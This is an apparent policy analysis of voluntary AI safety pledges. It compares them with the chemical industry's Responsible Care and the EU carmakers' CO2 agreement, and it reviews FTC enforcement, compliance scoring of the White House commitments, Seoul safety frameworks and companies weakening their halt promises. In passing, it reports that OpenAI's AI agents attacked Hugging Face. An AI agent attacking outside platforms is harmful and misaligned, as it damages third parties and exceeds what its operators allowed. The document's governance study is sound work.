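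A promise about the future is harder to use in a deception case. A company that sincerely intended to run the tests and later changed its mind may not have misled anyone when it made the promise. The case is stronger if the company leaves the promise on its website after abandoning it, because customers will take it as a description of what the company does now.

Vague wording can defeat the case at the start, because the commission's lawyers have to establish what the company led people to believe and then show that it wasn't true. A company that promised to "work toward" sharing information on risks could point to a couple of meetings as proof that it had. If it promised to keep weights "appropriately secure", each side could hire an expert to say what was appropriate. The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework by the French summit would be much easier to argue about, but the commission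 would still have to show that the missing document mattered to customers, and few people choose a chatbot based on its developer's safety framework.

Deception law also focuses on misled consumers, who aren't always the people these promises are meant to protect. The victims of a biological attack, for example, may never have used the model that helped the attacker or read anything its developer wrote.

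Even a successful FTC case may take years to produce a fine large enough to concern any AI developer. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. Instead, it obtains an order against further deception, and the company faces penalties if it violates that order. In 2011, the commission announced a settlement in which Facebook accepted such an order over broken privacy promises. Eight years later, in 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion after the commission accused it of violating the order.

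On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed that the commission is investigating AI developers across the industry, including Anthropic and OpenAI (Reuters, *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). According to Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026), the investigation had been under way for weeks and began before OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

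The investigation is not a finding that anyone broke the law, and it may not involve the 2023 or 2024 pledges. The FTC could examine companies' marketing claims. It could also use the ban on unfair practices, which covers substantial injuries that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that other benefits don't outweigh, whether or not a company broke a promise. A complaint that relied on one of the pledges would be much better evidence that deception law can enforce them.

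### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Other industries tried voluntary programmes long before AI developers did. By the late 1970s, critics were calling conventional environmental regulation inflexible, too costly and too complicated, according to *Greenwash or Green Gain* (2005), a law review article on environmental agreements.

One of the best-studied programmes is Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry began in October 1989. Five years earlier, a disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and the public tended to blame the whole industry. In polls, favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The Chemical Manufacturers Association required every member to adopt the programme, which had ten principles and more than 100 management practices.

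Each company nevertheless set its own targets and assessed its own progress. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction" of waste but specified no amount, so a company could have complied by using less office paper. When King and Lenox studied the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the association had not expelled any company for breaking the codes. They quoted one of its board members, who described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

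King and Lenox tested whether members cut pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used the toxic-release reports that American law requires factories to file, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of these companies belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, because a pound of arsenic is much more harmful than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then estimated how much a facility of a given size and line of business would normally emit, and scored each facility by how far it was above or below that amount.

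The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but members of the programme improved their scores more slowly than non-members. At company level the difference was statistically significant but small, at 0.045 a year on a measure whose yearly changes had a standard deviation of about 0.4. It was no longer significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, which in effect tests whether companies changed after they joined or left. They were therefore cautious about saying that the programme made members worse, but they found no sign that it improved their performance.

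After the programme began, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points in the company-level estimates, while members' rose by less than 2. King and Lenox suggested that Responsible Care may have turned public attention towards the companies outside it; if so, the programme did some good, though not in the way its founders had said it would.

Companies with worse pollution than their peers were more likely to be members. King and Lenox thought such companies might join for protection, because a programme that makes all its members look alike acts as a "smoke screen". They also considered that members might simply have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were.

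Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution*, tried to separate the effect of joining Responsible Care from existing differences between companies that joined and those that did not. They studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and predicted participation partly from whether a company had belonged to the trade association before the programme existed. They estimated that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase amounts to roughly four years of progress. The estimate assumes that earlier membership affected later pollution only through Responsible Care. That assumption may be wrong, because companies that join trade associations could differ in other ways too. Still, two studies with different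 methods failed to find the benefit that the industry had promised.

A voluntary code may do more for safety than for pollution, because companies have a strong reason of their own to prevent accidents. An explosion wrecks the company's plant and injures its workers, while neighbours bear much of the harm from a toxic release. Accidents in the American chemical industry cause losses of $3 billion to $5 billion a year, according to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents*.

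The chemical industry eventually changed the programme. *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002) reported that industry representatives answered King and Lenox's findings by saying that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme required third-party verification. Outside certification became compulsory for members in 2005, more than fifteen years after the programme began. King later wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes discipline their members through outside pressure or the threat of regulation, and that impartial checks on compliance also appear necessary.

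After the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear plant operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. King and Lenox report that the institute twice passed an assessment to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The operators knew that the commission could close a plant, so they had good reason to take their colleagues' criticism seriously.

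### The European carmakers' agreement

In 1998 the European carmakers' association, ACEA, promised the European Commission that its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008, about a quarter less than in 1995. The Commission said it would propose a law if the carmakers failed.

Carmakers missed their target. New cars sold in the European Union averaged about 154 grams of CO2 per kilometre in 2008, down from about 186 in 1995, which was roughly 70% of the promised cut. The Commission had already announced in 2007 that it would legislate, and Regulation 443/2009 followed in April 2009. It set an average of 130 grams, phased in between 2012 and 2015, with charges that rose to €95 per excess gram for every car sold. By 2015 the average was about 120 grams. Official emissions fell about twice as fast after 2008 as before, although the gap between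 official tests and real driving also widened, and fuel prices and tax changes had some influence.

This agreement is a fairly good example of an interim measure. It set a numerical target and a deadline, governments collected the figures, and everyone could see the failure in time for the Commission to act on its threat. The law also corrected a weakness in the agreement. ACEA's target applied to the industry as a whole, so a company that sold heavy cars could hope that makers of small cars would achieve the necessary cuts. The regulation gave each manufacturer its own target.

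But the same case can also support the view that pledges mainly postpone rules. Europe probably did not need ten years to discover free-riding, yet the law came eleven years after the promise and did not begin to apply to new cars until three years after that.

### When companies follow through

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examined which American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 kept their commitments to regulate themselves. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. The second finding complicates the impression from the chemical and car cases that a bigger threat is always better.

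This need not contradict the formula V ≤ p × L, which mainly explains why a company signs. A company that signs under threat may only want the threat to go away, and may lose interest once it has. Regular inspection keeps the pressure on afterwards. A government that wants a company to keep its promise probably needs inspectors as well as a credible bill.

Short and Toffel also found that facilities with a poor record of obeying the law were less likely to keep their commitments. They concluded that self-regulation cannot replace traditional enforcement. In AI, the least careful developers may likewise be the least likely to keep their promises, even though theirs are the promises a government would most like to rely on.

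### How far the comparison with AI goes

The Seoul commitments are uncomfortably similar to Responsible Care. Companies that signed them judge themselves against their own thresholds, much as each chemical company chose its own targets. AI developers also share a reputation. A serious accident at one would probably increase demand for rules on all of them, so a careless company can harm the careful ones while still looking respectable for having signed the same document.

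Some differences from the chemical industry make AI easier to govern through voluntary commitments. King and Lenox studied an industry of about 1,500 companies, while only twenty have signed the Seoul commitments and fewer still are near the frontier. With so few companies, AI is closer to nuclear power. The AI companies also made their promises to governments, which can propose a law if companies break their promises, whereas the Chemical Manufacturers Association could at most expel a member.

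Other differences are less favorable to the AI pledges. The nuclear operators faced little competition, and their regulator could shut them down. Frontier AI companies compete fiercely, and when they made the pledges no American or British authority inspected their models under a licensing law. The facilities Short and Toffel studied already had duties under the Clean Air Act, so regulators had a reason to visit them and could also see whether they were keeping their voluntary commitments.

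The biggest difference between Responsible Care and the AI pledges may be the available data. Researchers could judge Responsible Care only because a binding rule required both members and non-members to report their toxic releases every year. King and Lenox remarked that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI companies signed their pledges without any comparable reporting duty. Even with such a duty, it would be hard to judge the pledges by counting severe harms, because a year without a catastrophe could mean that the safeguards worked or that nobody tried to defeat them. Researchers would have to rely on tests and security audits instead, and companies currently control access to most of these.

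Governments also have less time to act on AI. The European Commission could watch car emissions for almost a decade because the average car changed slowly, and the last few grams mattered about as much as the first. GPT-4 fell behind the frontier long before a ten-year agreement signed in 2023 would have reached its first deadline. A government that wanted to copy the carmakers' agreement for AI would need to check progress within months and have a bill ready in case a company missed its commitments.

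## Checking the White House commitments against company disclosures

No agency was responsible for checking whether companies kept their White House commitments. Academics and journalists did it instead, and they could see only what the companies published. The most thorough attempt is the August 2025 study by Wang and colleagues, who used public evidence to score all sixteen signatories as of 31 December 2024. The average company got slightly over half of the available points.

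### Turning a clause into a yes-or-no question

Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Some needed little interpretation, such as whether a company had joined a forum on safety standards, but others needed a lot. The seventh commitment mentions "empowering trust and safety teams", but the White House never explained what that meant. The researchers gave a company the point if it publicly identified such a team and its documents showed that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

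Only Google and Inflection got the point for empowering a trust and safety team. Google's team reviews products before launch, and Inflection's safety team can block malicious users. OpenAI had a board committee on safety and security, and Microsoft had a responsible AI council, but the scorers gave neither company the point because they found nothing about how it empowered a trust and safety team. Other scorers could reasonably have decided that a board committee was better than what the clause asked for.

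Two members of the team separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, recording a source and a quotation for each. They agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole team settled the other 117. Two people who each answered yes at random half the time would agree on about half, so the scorers achieved only about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. One indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points of a company's score, so a gap of that size between two companies means very little.

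OpenAI scored highest, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators (83.3%). It missed the points for having an insider-threat programme, fully describing its model's limitations, describing appropriate uses, empowering a trust and safety team, and helping citizens understand AI. Apple met four indicators (13.3%), though it had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

Every indicator counts equally, so commitments with more indicators carry more weight. Public reporting has seven indicators and outside reporting of flaws has two, so a company gains far more from a detailed model card (a document describing a model and its tests) than from a good bug bounty. If each commitment counted equally, the average score would fall from about 52% to 48%.

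The choice of flagship model also affects a company's score. For Microsoft, the team chose Phi-4, a small model built in-house, even though Microsoft also sells OpenAI's much more capable models. Microsoft lost a point because the Phi-4 report had no test results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. But Phi-4 was well behind the industry frontier, so the July 2023 text arguably didn't require Microsoft to report on it.

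### Where companies scored well and badly

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score | Companies with 0% | Companies with 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | 6 | 2 |
| Information sharing | 4 | 50% | 0 | 2 |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% | 11 | 0 |
| Outside reporting of flaws | 2 | 34% | 8 | 3 |
| Marking AI content | 4 | 92% | 1 | 14 |
| Public reports | 7 | 64% | 0 | 1 |
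| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% | 0 | 1 |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | 5 | 0 |

The high score for marking AI content is partly a result of the scoring method. The commitment covers only audio and images, and a company whose flagship model produced neither got all four points automatically. Palantir got four of its 11 total points this way. Without this commitment, its overall score would drop from 36.7% to 26.9% (7 out of 26). Companies that do make audio or images still averaged about 84% for marking content, according to Wang and colleagues, and many of them followed a shared industry standard for recording where an image came from. Apple, the exception, said it intended to label generated images, but the scorers found no evidence that it had started.

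Model-weight security had the lowest average. Only OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Google got any points, and only Anthropic reported having an insider-threat programme. Meta said it intended to have one, which didn't earn a point. Companies have some reason for secrecy here, but each of the three practices was disclosed by at least one company, so the others could probably have said more without much danger.

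Silence about security, which earned a zero, is also less worrying from Meta, Nvidia and Stability AI than from a company that keeps its best model secret, because these three let anyone download the weights of the flagship models on which the team scored them. They still had something to protect before release, since the White House commitment concerns proprietary and unreleased weights.

Companies can't use secrecy to excuse their low score for outside reporting of flaws, because bug bounties only work if outsiders know about them. The team found nothing it could credit at eight companies. Apple had extended its bounty to the servers that process users' AI requests but not to the AI models themselves, and Salesforce advertised a bounty without making clear whether it covered AI.

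The scoring was too harsh on some of the other eight companies. The White House text lets companies either offer new bounties or prizes or add AI systems to an existing bug bounty. Wang and colleagues made each option a separate indicator, so Google and Meta, which took the second option, got half marks even though they had kept their promise. If either option earned full marks, the average would rise from 34% to 50%.

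For information sharing, every company got a point for belonging to a consortium run by the American AI safety institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with government, because they had signed agreements giving the institute access to their models. The team didn't count sales to federal agencies or testimony to Congress. Some of the other fourteen companies may have shared information with officials in confidence, which outsiders couldn't detect.

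All sixteen companies reported what their models could do. Wang and colleagues note that the market rewards this anyway, since listing a model's capabilities also advertises it. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI. Microsoft had made a video series with the comedian Trevor Noah, but the scorers wanted a sustained effort.

### Which figures to use

The study's figures don't all agree. The text lists Anthropic and Microsoft at 83.3%, level with OpenAI, and Google at 80%. In the table of scores by commitment, Anthropic has 24 points, Google 23 and Microsoft 22, which would be 80%, 76.7% and 73.3%. The table is more likely to be right, because the study's averages for groups of companies match the table and not the text.

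This probably also explains why the overall average is 52.3% in one version of the paper and 53.3% in another. Calculating the average from the table gives the lower figure, and using the listed scores for Anthropic, Microsoft and Google gives the higher one.

The abstract gives an average score of 17% for model-weight security, while the body of one version gives 22.9%. Each of the sixteen companies could earn three points, so these averages correspond to 8 out of 48 points (16.7%) and 11 out of 48 (22.9%). The three-point difference almost certainly comes from Palantir, which gets no security points in the table but all three in the appendix, where it receives them automatically because, as far as the team knew, it didn't develop frontier models. It would make more sense to leave Palantir out, since it had no frontier weights to protect, and that gives 8 out of 45, or 17.8%. On any of these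 figures, companies published very little about how they protected their weights.

### Two checks after one year

A year earlier, for the MIT Technology Review article *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?*, Heikkila (2024) had asked the seven original signatories what they had done about each commitment. All except Inflection replied, and outside researchers commented on the answers.

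She found progress on red-teaming, watermarks and safety research, but less evidence of information sharing, outside reporting of flaws and public reporting. The Benton Institute's summary of the article adds that it wasn't clear what the commitments themselves had changed. Merve Hickok, a University of Michigan lecturer quoted in the magazine, was harsher. According to *Hickok* (Hindi, 2024), a news item from her university, she thought companies were "nowhere near" developing safe and trustworthy AI and wanted regulation. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, which drew on work by the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, called adherence "patchy".

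Asking companies can reveal things they haven't published, but a company answering a journalist will describe itself favourably. Wang and colleagues compared such descriptions with the documents and disagreed with several. But their method gives a company no credit for anything it did without writing about it.

MIT Technology Review saw progress on red-teaming, while Wang and colleagues found an average score of only 35%. The results differ mostly because the two checks covered different sets of companies. The seven original signatories got 12 of 21 possible red-teaming points, or 57%, while the nine later ones got 5 of 27, or 19%. Wang and colleagues also scored strictly, giving Salesforce nothing for the 19 internal red-teaming exercises it reported because it hadn't shown that they covered misuse, societal risks and national security.

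### Disclosure, compliance and effect

A company discloses when it publishes evidence of what it did, and complies when it does what it promised. The pledge has an effect when it leads the company to do something it wouldn't otherwise have done. Suppose a developer has run a good insider-threat programme since 2021 but never mentioned it in public. It complies with that part of the security commitment, but it has disclosed nothing, and the pledge has had no effect on it.

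Wang and colleagues state openly that they measured disclosure. An entry of "No relevant evidence found" may mean that the company broke its promise, or that it kept the promise without publishing evidence. The scorers may also have missed a document, although they searched systematically with the help of an AI search tool.

The scores can also be too generous. The team gave a company credit for one step towards meeting a commitment even when its other conduct worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platform prevents the detection of some child abuse material. A company that describes a security practice in a blog post also gets the point, whether or not its staff follow the practice.

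Public reporting is the one commitment where failing to disclose is nearly the same as failing to comply, because the companies promised to publish. It therefore provides the study's best evidence of broken promises. Companies got 64% of the points for it, and only Anthropic got all seven. Google and Meta described how they had tested their models against attack but didn't publish the results. At least ten companies, including Microsoft and Nvidia, got no point for reporting safety evaluations of their flagship models.

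Even this 36% isn't quite a breach rate, because some flagship models may have fallen outside the commitment's scope, as Phi-4 probably did, and companies may withhold findings that would be dangerous to publish. But neither exception excuses OpenAI, Apple and Inflection for failing to report what their models are suitable for.

### Did the pledge change anything?

The study has no scores from before July 2023, so it can't show whether companies improved after signing. Some of the credited work was older than the pledge. OpenAI announced its bug bounty in April 2023, three months before it signed, and got both points for outside reporting of flaws. Two of Meta's points, for climate research and AI education, come from documents dated 2022. Salesforce's point for protecting children rests on an initiative from 2019.

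The red-teaming scores have a similar problem. Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI each got a point for outside testing because they took part in a public red-teaming challenge in August 2023. They didn't sign the commitments until September, so although they had tested with outsiders, they hadn't done it to fulfil the commitments.

The pledge may have contributed to other actions that came later. Four signatories founded the Frontier Model Forum within days of the White House ceremony, though they may have planned it beforehand. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic made agreements with the American safety institute, which hadn't existed when they signed the pledge. But the institute's creation and Biden's executive order gave them other reasons to cooperate.

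The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69.0% on average, compared with 42.5% for the eight that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suggest that the commitments fitted the first group's business better. The White House had started with companies that built frontier models, which probably already had red teams and model cards. The first group's two extra months are unlikely to explain the gap, because both groups had at least fifteen months before the scoring date.

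Inflection is a useful test of that explanation. It signed on the first day but was much smaller than the other six original signatories, and Microsoft had hired most of its staff in March 2024. It scored 36.7%, below the average for the September group, while the other six averaged 74.4%. If signing early had made the difference, Inflection should have scored higher.

Those six are also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, while the ten signatories outside it averaged 39.0%. Membership itself earned a company two points, one for sharing information with other companies and one for belonging to a forum that shares information on risks, which accounts for 6.7 percentage points of the gap. Amazon and Meta had also been members for only seven months when the scoring period ended. The gap is therefore not enough to conclude that the forum made its members more responsible.

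To find out whether the pledge had any effect, researchers would have to score the same companies before and after they signed, and compare them with similar companies that didn't sign. They have no compulsory reports like those King and Lenox had for the chemical industry, so they would have to search archived websites for old policies and model cards, which would again show only what companies had chosen to write down. If a company started publishing in 2023 what it had already been doing for years, the pledge would look like a success. That would be partly true, because the public would know more, but the company's models would be no safer.

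## Checking the Seoul commitments against safety frameworks and release decisions

The Seoul pledge is easier to check than the White House commitments because part of it had a deadline. Each company that signed in May 2024 promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. Nine of the sixteen did, and xAI published a draft. The other six had published nothing that qualified as a safety framework.

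### Who published a framework

In December 2025, METR compared the published frameworks and recorded which ones contain capability thresholds and which say when the company would stop deploying or developing a model. The table covers all twenty signatories and adds when each framework was published. An asterisk marks the four late signatories.

| Company | Framework by the Paris summit? | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development |
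|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes (2023) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes (2023) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes (2024) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| G42 | Yes (February 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes (February 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes (February 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes (February 2025) | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | Draft only; final version August 2025 | Yes | Yes | No |
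| Magic* | Yes (2024) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Naver | Yes (2024) | No | Yes | No |
| Nvidia* | No, but by March 2025 | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | Yes (February 2025) | No | No | No |
| IBM | No; a summary of existing practices | – | – | – |
| Samsung | No; a framework for on-device AI only | – | – | – |
| Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | No | – | – | – |
| 01.AI*, MiniMax* | No | – | – | – |

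All twelve companies with a framework signed the Seoul pledge, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had theirs before they signed. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, according to METR's *Published company policies*. Four months after Seoul, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted only four companies with a framework, by its own definition. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and G42 then published theirs in the month of the summit set as the pledge's deadline. The deadline is the obvious explanation, and the cluster is fairly good evidence that the pledge led companies to write frameworks they would otherwise have written later or not at all.

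The number of companies that broke the promise depends on whether one includes IBM and Samsung. METR lists six signatories without a framework and describes those two separately. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight out of twenty, including all three Chinese signatories. Eight seems fairer, since neither IBM's summary nor Samsung's document sets out how the company would manage severe risks from frontier models.

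Some of the eight have a partial excuse. Inflection had already lost most of its staff when it signed, and a company that no longer builds frontier models has little to put in a framework. 01.AI and MiniMax signed only days before the deadline. But Zhipu and Mistral had nine months, and both kept building large models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which collected evidence until 3 June 2026, found that neither had published a framework by then. METR's total also did not change between March and December 2025. The deadline seems to have stopped prompting companies to publish within a few weeks of the summit, and nothing happened to those that ignored it. The British government still lists them as having agreed to the commitments.

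### What the frameworks contain

A safety framework can lack the thresholds and the promise to halt that the Seoul text requires. In December 2025, only six of the twenty signatories had thresholds and both kinds of halting condition: Anthropic, Google, G42, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

That count is slightly strict. The UK government text lets companies define thresholds by estimates of risk or by the safeguards in place, so Naver and Nvidia could argue that they don't need capability thresholds. Amazon and xAI are harder to excuse, because paragraph IV covers both development and deployment, and they say only when they would stop deploying a model.

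The Midas Project (2025) reached a similar conclusion nine days after the summit opened. It reported that most of the original signatories had not fully kept the promise, including Meta, which had published a framework, and Mistral, which had not.

The frameworks mostly use what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls if-then commitments, in which the company adds a certain safeguard if a model reaches a certain capability. The difficult part is defining the condition. For biological weapons, a model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold if it gives a novice meaningful help to create a known biological threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Because this baseline is fixed, a dangerous release by a competitor doesn't make OpenAI's own model look safer.

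Meta's framework, as METR quotes it, defined thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Meta also promised to stop development if a model reached the critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk, which sounds as firm as anything in the Seoul text. But if a competitor had already released a model that could do the same thing, Meta's model would not uniquely enable the scenario, and the promise could in effect no longer apply.

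### How outsiders graded the frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve frameworks for SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management. They adapted 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and rated each company from 0% to 100% on each. One criterion is whether the company states the most risk it is willing to accept, perhaps as a number of deaths. Firm commitments scored higher than statements that a company "may consider" something. One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the four groups of criteria, another did the fourth, and two more checked all the scores for consistency.

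Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, G42 with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%.

The scores are low partly because the standard is high. Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational and say that low scores may be natural in such a young field. A nuclear operator can use decades of records to estimate how often a pump fails, but nobody has comparable records for AI-assisted attacks. A company could also keep every Seoul promise and still score badly, because the pledge doesn't require an executive risk officer or an internal audit. Anthropic's score of roughly a third therefore doesn't mean that it is doing a third of what the pledge requires.

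Comparing the companies with each other avoids some of this problem. Stelling and colleagues combined the best score that any company achieved on each criterion. A company that adopted all of these best practices would score 54%, three times the median. It would have little basis for calling them impossible, since another company had already put each of them in writing.

The figure probably overstates what a leading developer would accept, though. A company that is unlikely to reach the threshold soon can easily make a strict promise. If the best halting procedure came from a company far behind the frontier, OpenAI could reasonably reply that the other company will never have to use it. Even so, many of the missing items wouldn't delay a release. The biggest gap was in risk governance, where a company that copied the best practices would score 75%, while the median company scored 20%. Companies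 don't need better science to make governance decisions such as who can veto a release. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

The thresholds were also weak. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. No company scored above 10% on looking for kinds of risk that weren't already on its list. Cohere did explain some of its exclusions. It left out nuclear risks and self-replicating AI because it considered research on their likelihood immature. That view is scientifically defensible, but it is an odd reason to leave risks out of a document that was supposed to focus on severe ones.

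SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which then came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish the reasons for every score, so a sceptical reader can check G42's, but it would have been better if someone else had graded it.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, used a different method. It gave seven experts a file of evidence on nine companies. The experts gave each company letter grades in six areas and could decide for themselves which evidence mattered most. For safety frameworks, Anthropic got B-, OpenAI C+, Google DeepMind C, Meta C- and xAI D.

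This order matches the SaferAI study's, except that Google and Meta change places. But the two gradings aren't independent, because the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's list of indicators and some of its evidence, although its own panel did all the scoring. The gradings also cover different policy versions. For Anthropic, Stelling and colleagues assessed the policy from May 2025, and the panel assessed one from April 2026.

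Signing the Seoul commitments made no visible difference to the panel's grades for four companies that had no safety framework. Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, signed and got a D-, the same grade as Alibaba Cloud, which didn't sign. Mistral signed and got an F, as did DeepSeek, which hadn't signed.

Like the scores for the White House commitments, both gradings measure what companies wrote and not what they did.

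### Late and missing safety reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model, without the model card that would normally describe its safety tests. The card came out about three weeks later, and critics complained that it contained little about dangerous capabilities or outside testing. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. According to TIME, Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

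Google's reply deals with testing, but the complaint was mainly about disclosure, which the Seoul text treats separately. Paragraph I requires a company to assess risks before deployment, and Google may well have done that. Paragraph VII requires it to be publicly transparent about how it carries out its commitments, but doesn't say when. Publishing three weeks after release therefore didn't clearly break the commitment, even though people used the model during that time without knowing how Google had tested it.

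The "experimental" label is a weaker defence. The text has no exception for experiments, and a model carries the same risks whatever its developer calls it. If the label were enough, a company could label every model experimental and publish the safety report once most people had stopped paying attention. Still, the parliamentarians would have had a much easier case if the text had required publication on the day of release.

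xAI's conduct in 2025 looks worse. Stelling and colleagues report that it released Grok 4 in July without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. Its draft framework had contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4's results on cyber evaluations exceeded them. When xAI published the final framework in August, those thresholds were gone.

This comes close to a clear breach of the halt promise. xAI could say that the thresholds were only in a draft and that nobody should hold it to a draft. But it had offered that draft as its response to the Seoul deadline. Either the draft counted, and xAI released a model that exceeded its thresholds, or it didn't, and xAI missed the deadline by six months. (Exceeding a capability threshold would still have been acceptable if xAI's safeguards kept the remaining risk low enough. Without a report at the time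 of release, outsiders couldn't judge that.)

The Seoul text leaves unclear whether giving a model to thousands of a company's own employees counts as deployment. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI's outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". If such use counts as deployment, paragraph I required a risk assessment first, though not necessarily one by outsiders. If it doesn't, a developer can use a dangerous model internally for months before the duty to assess it applies. OpenAI was the only company that disclosed the order of its outside testing and internal use, so the others may be no better.

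### Conditions on the halt promise

OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025. The new version lets it adjust its safeguards in response to another developer's release if it acknowledges the change publicly, the overall risk of severe harm does not increase, and its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's.

To illustrate the reasoning with invented numbers, suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 of every 100 attempts to misuse a dangerous model, and a competitor then releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop only 50. Anyone with bad intentions will use the competitor's model. OpenAI could then weaken its safeguards until they stop only 60 and argue that total risk has hardly changed, while still being more careful than its competitor.

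The conditions prevent OpenAI from lowering its standards below its competitor's, so this clause alone doesn't produce an endless race to the bottom. But if every company adopted it, each could lower its standards to just above those of the least careful developer. The argument about total risk also gets weaker as more companies follow, because an attacker who fails with one model can try the others. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could let the whole industry weaken its standards over time.

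Anthropic went further with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The earlier policy promised to pause if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) reported that, under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do on its own from more ambitious measures it recommends to the whole industry. It also requires a risk report every three to six months, which gives outsiders more to read than the old policy did.

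The Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their pause pledges, and one reviewer said Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". That leaves only two of the six signatories that had thresholds and both halting conditions in December 2025, Microsoft and G42, and the institute didn't assess either of them.

There is a reasonable argument for these changes. If a careful company stops while others continue, similar models still reach the market, and the company can no longer do safety research on the best systems or influence how others behave. Its managers are also unlikely to keep a promise they privately regard as foolish once keeping it hurts the business. On this view, dropping the promise early is more honest than leaving it on the website and breaking it later.

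But the companies knew about competition when they signed. Governments wanted a promise in large part because of competition, and a promise that lapses when competitors behave badly doesn't apply in the situation it was meant for.

### Do the changes breach paragraph IV?

The argument that they do is based on the wording. Paragraph IV doesn't mention competitors. The revision clause lets companies change their approaches "to meeting Outcomes 1, 2 and 3", and Outcome 1 is that they manage risks effectively. A company can change how it meets an outcome, but it still has to meet it. If it keeps building a model whose risks it can't control, on the grounds that a competitor is doing the same, it seems to be giving up on Outcome 1.

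The defence has two parts, which don't help OpenAI and Anthropic equally. The first is a broad reading of the revision clause, under which a company may drop even its promise to halt if it explains why. The second is the note on thresholds at the end of the text, which allows a company to define them by "deployment contexts" and "other relevant risk factors". A company could use this note to define intolerable risk by how much risk its own model adds to what already exists. When a competitor releases something dangerous, the added risk falls, and the company may still honestly promise to halt above its threshold.

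OpenAI's clause fits this defence reasonably well. It leaves the promise in place, lets OpenAI adjust the safeguards, and requires it to disclose the change publicly. The text allows thresholds that move with the market, though governments may not have expected that.

Anthropic's change is harder to defend this way. According to the Future of Life Institute, the new policy replaces a commitment to pause with "consideration" of one, depending on competitors. That isn't a promise to halt above any threshold. Anthropic would have to rely on the broad reading of the revision clause, because on the narrow reading its policy no longer sets out the process that paragraph IV requires.

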